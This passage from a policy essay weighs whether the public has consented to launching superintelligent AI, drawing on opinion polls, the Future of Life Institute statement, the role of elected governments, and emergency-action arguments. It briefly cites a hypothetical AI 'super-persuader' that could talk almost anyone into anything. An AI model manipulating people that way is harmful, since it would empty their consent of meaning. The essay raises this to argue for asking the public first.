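Public consultations on AI have had much less power. In 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen people to spend three weekends discussing AI's place in Europe. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. Both groups could give advice but could not hold back a product.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would give the public something closer to a veto. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it. But the statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is enough or who should measure it. Without those details, people could easily end up arguing over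 which poll to believe.

Polls suggest that most Americans have not agreed to a fast launch. In a 2025 Gallup poll, about 80% chose keeping rules on safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Austin cites a more recent Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

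Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. More people wanted a pause than regulation, even though a pause would probably need government enforcement. The wording may explain this, because people who dislike data centres might support the pause for that reason alone.

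As reported, none of these questions mentioned how long a delay would last or who might die during it. It would be better to ask respondents to choose between launching today with a 50% risk of catastrophe and launching in nine years with a 20% risk, and to tell them that many people now alive would die in the meantime. Their answers might be quite different. Even so, wording alone probably doesn't explain majorities this large.

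### "Elected governments already supply consent"

One view is that a launch that breaks no law has all the consent it needs, because people elect governments partly to decide about risks that voters have no time to study. Voters don't hold a referendum on each new vaccine, for example. California's governor, an elected official, chose to leave the decision with the companies when he vetoed a ban on unreasonably dangerous AI releases.

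A government can consent to a launch on behalf of its own citizens, though not another country's, without getting each citizen's direct approval, but only if it has considered the question. Austin complains that the Trump administration's approach to AI reflects no legislative choice, transparent process or public vote. A legislature gives some consent on its citizens' behalf when it debates a launch and allows it, but not when it fails to object because it never discussed the launch.

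### "The public is uninformed and easily steered"

Bostrom and colleagues note that a decision-maker who cannot follow a technical argument has to treat AI as a black box and choose between experts who disagree. Most voters are in that position. The Cambridge review suggests that a small group of residents can learn enough in four months to judge a narrow question, but it does not suggest that millions of voters can. Experts could estimate the risk and leave a representative body to decide how much of it to accept, since that decision is not a technical one.

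Steering is harder to prevent. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had better data and a more polished argument. Elected representatives may also publicly oppose what they privately support. In 1982 the head of another biotechnology company needed the council's approval for a new site. He said Vellucci told him privately that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city.

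AI could make meaningful consent much harder to obtain. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Agreement won this way would mean little, and they suggest people might need AI advisers of their own before their consent could count. This is a good reason to ask the public before anyone launches such a system, while people can still refuse.

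### "Whoever can act must sometimes act"

Some people who work on AI safety expect that a small group may one day be able to prevent a catastrophe when no competent international body exists to ask. They think the group would have to act, but should then leave the long-term future to a fairer process instead of imposing its own values. Most people accept a similar rule in ordinary emergencies, where a passer-by may break down a stranger's door to put out a fire but gains no right to the house by doing so.

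An emergency justifies only what is needed to end it. It is usually a better excuse for stopping a launch than for ordering one, because people can still choose to launch after a stop. It is a weaker excuse for a company that has warned of the emergency for years, because the company has had time to ask a legislature for authority, or at least to publish the conditions under which it would act and let others object. An advocate who decides alone that the emergency has arrived is relying on judgement that her wish to launch may have distorted.
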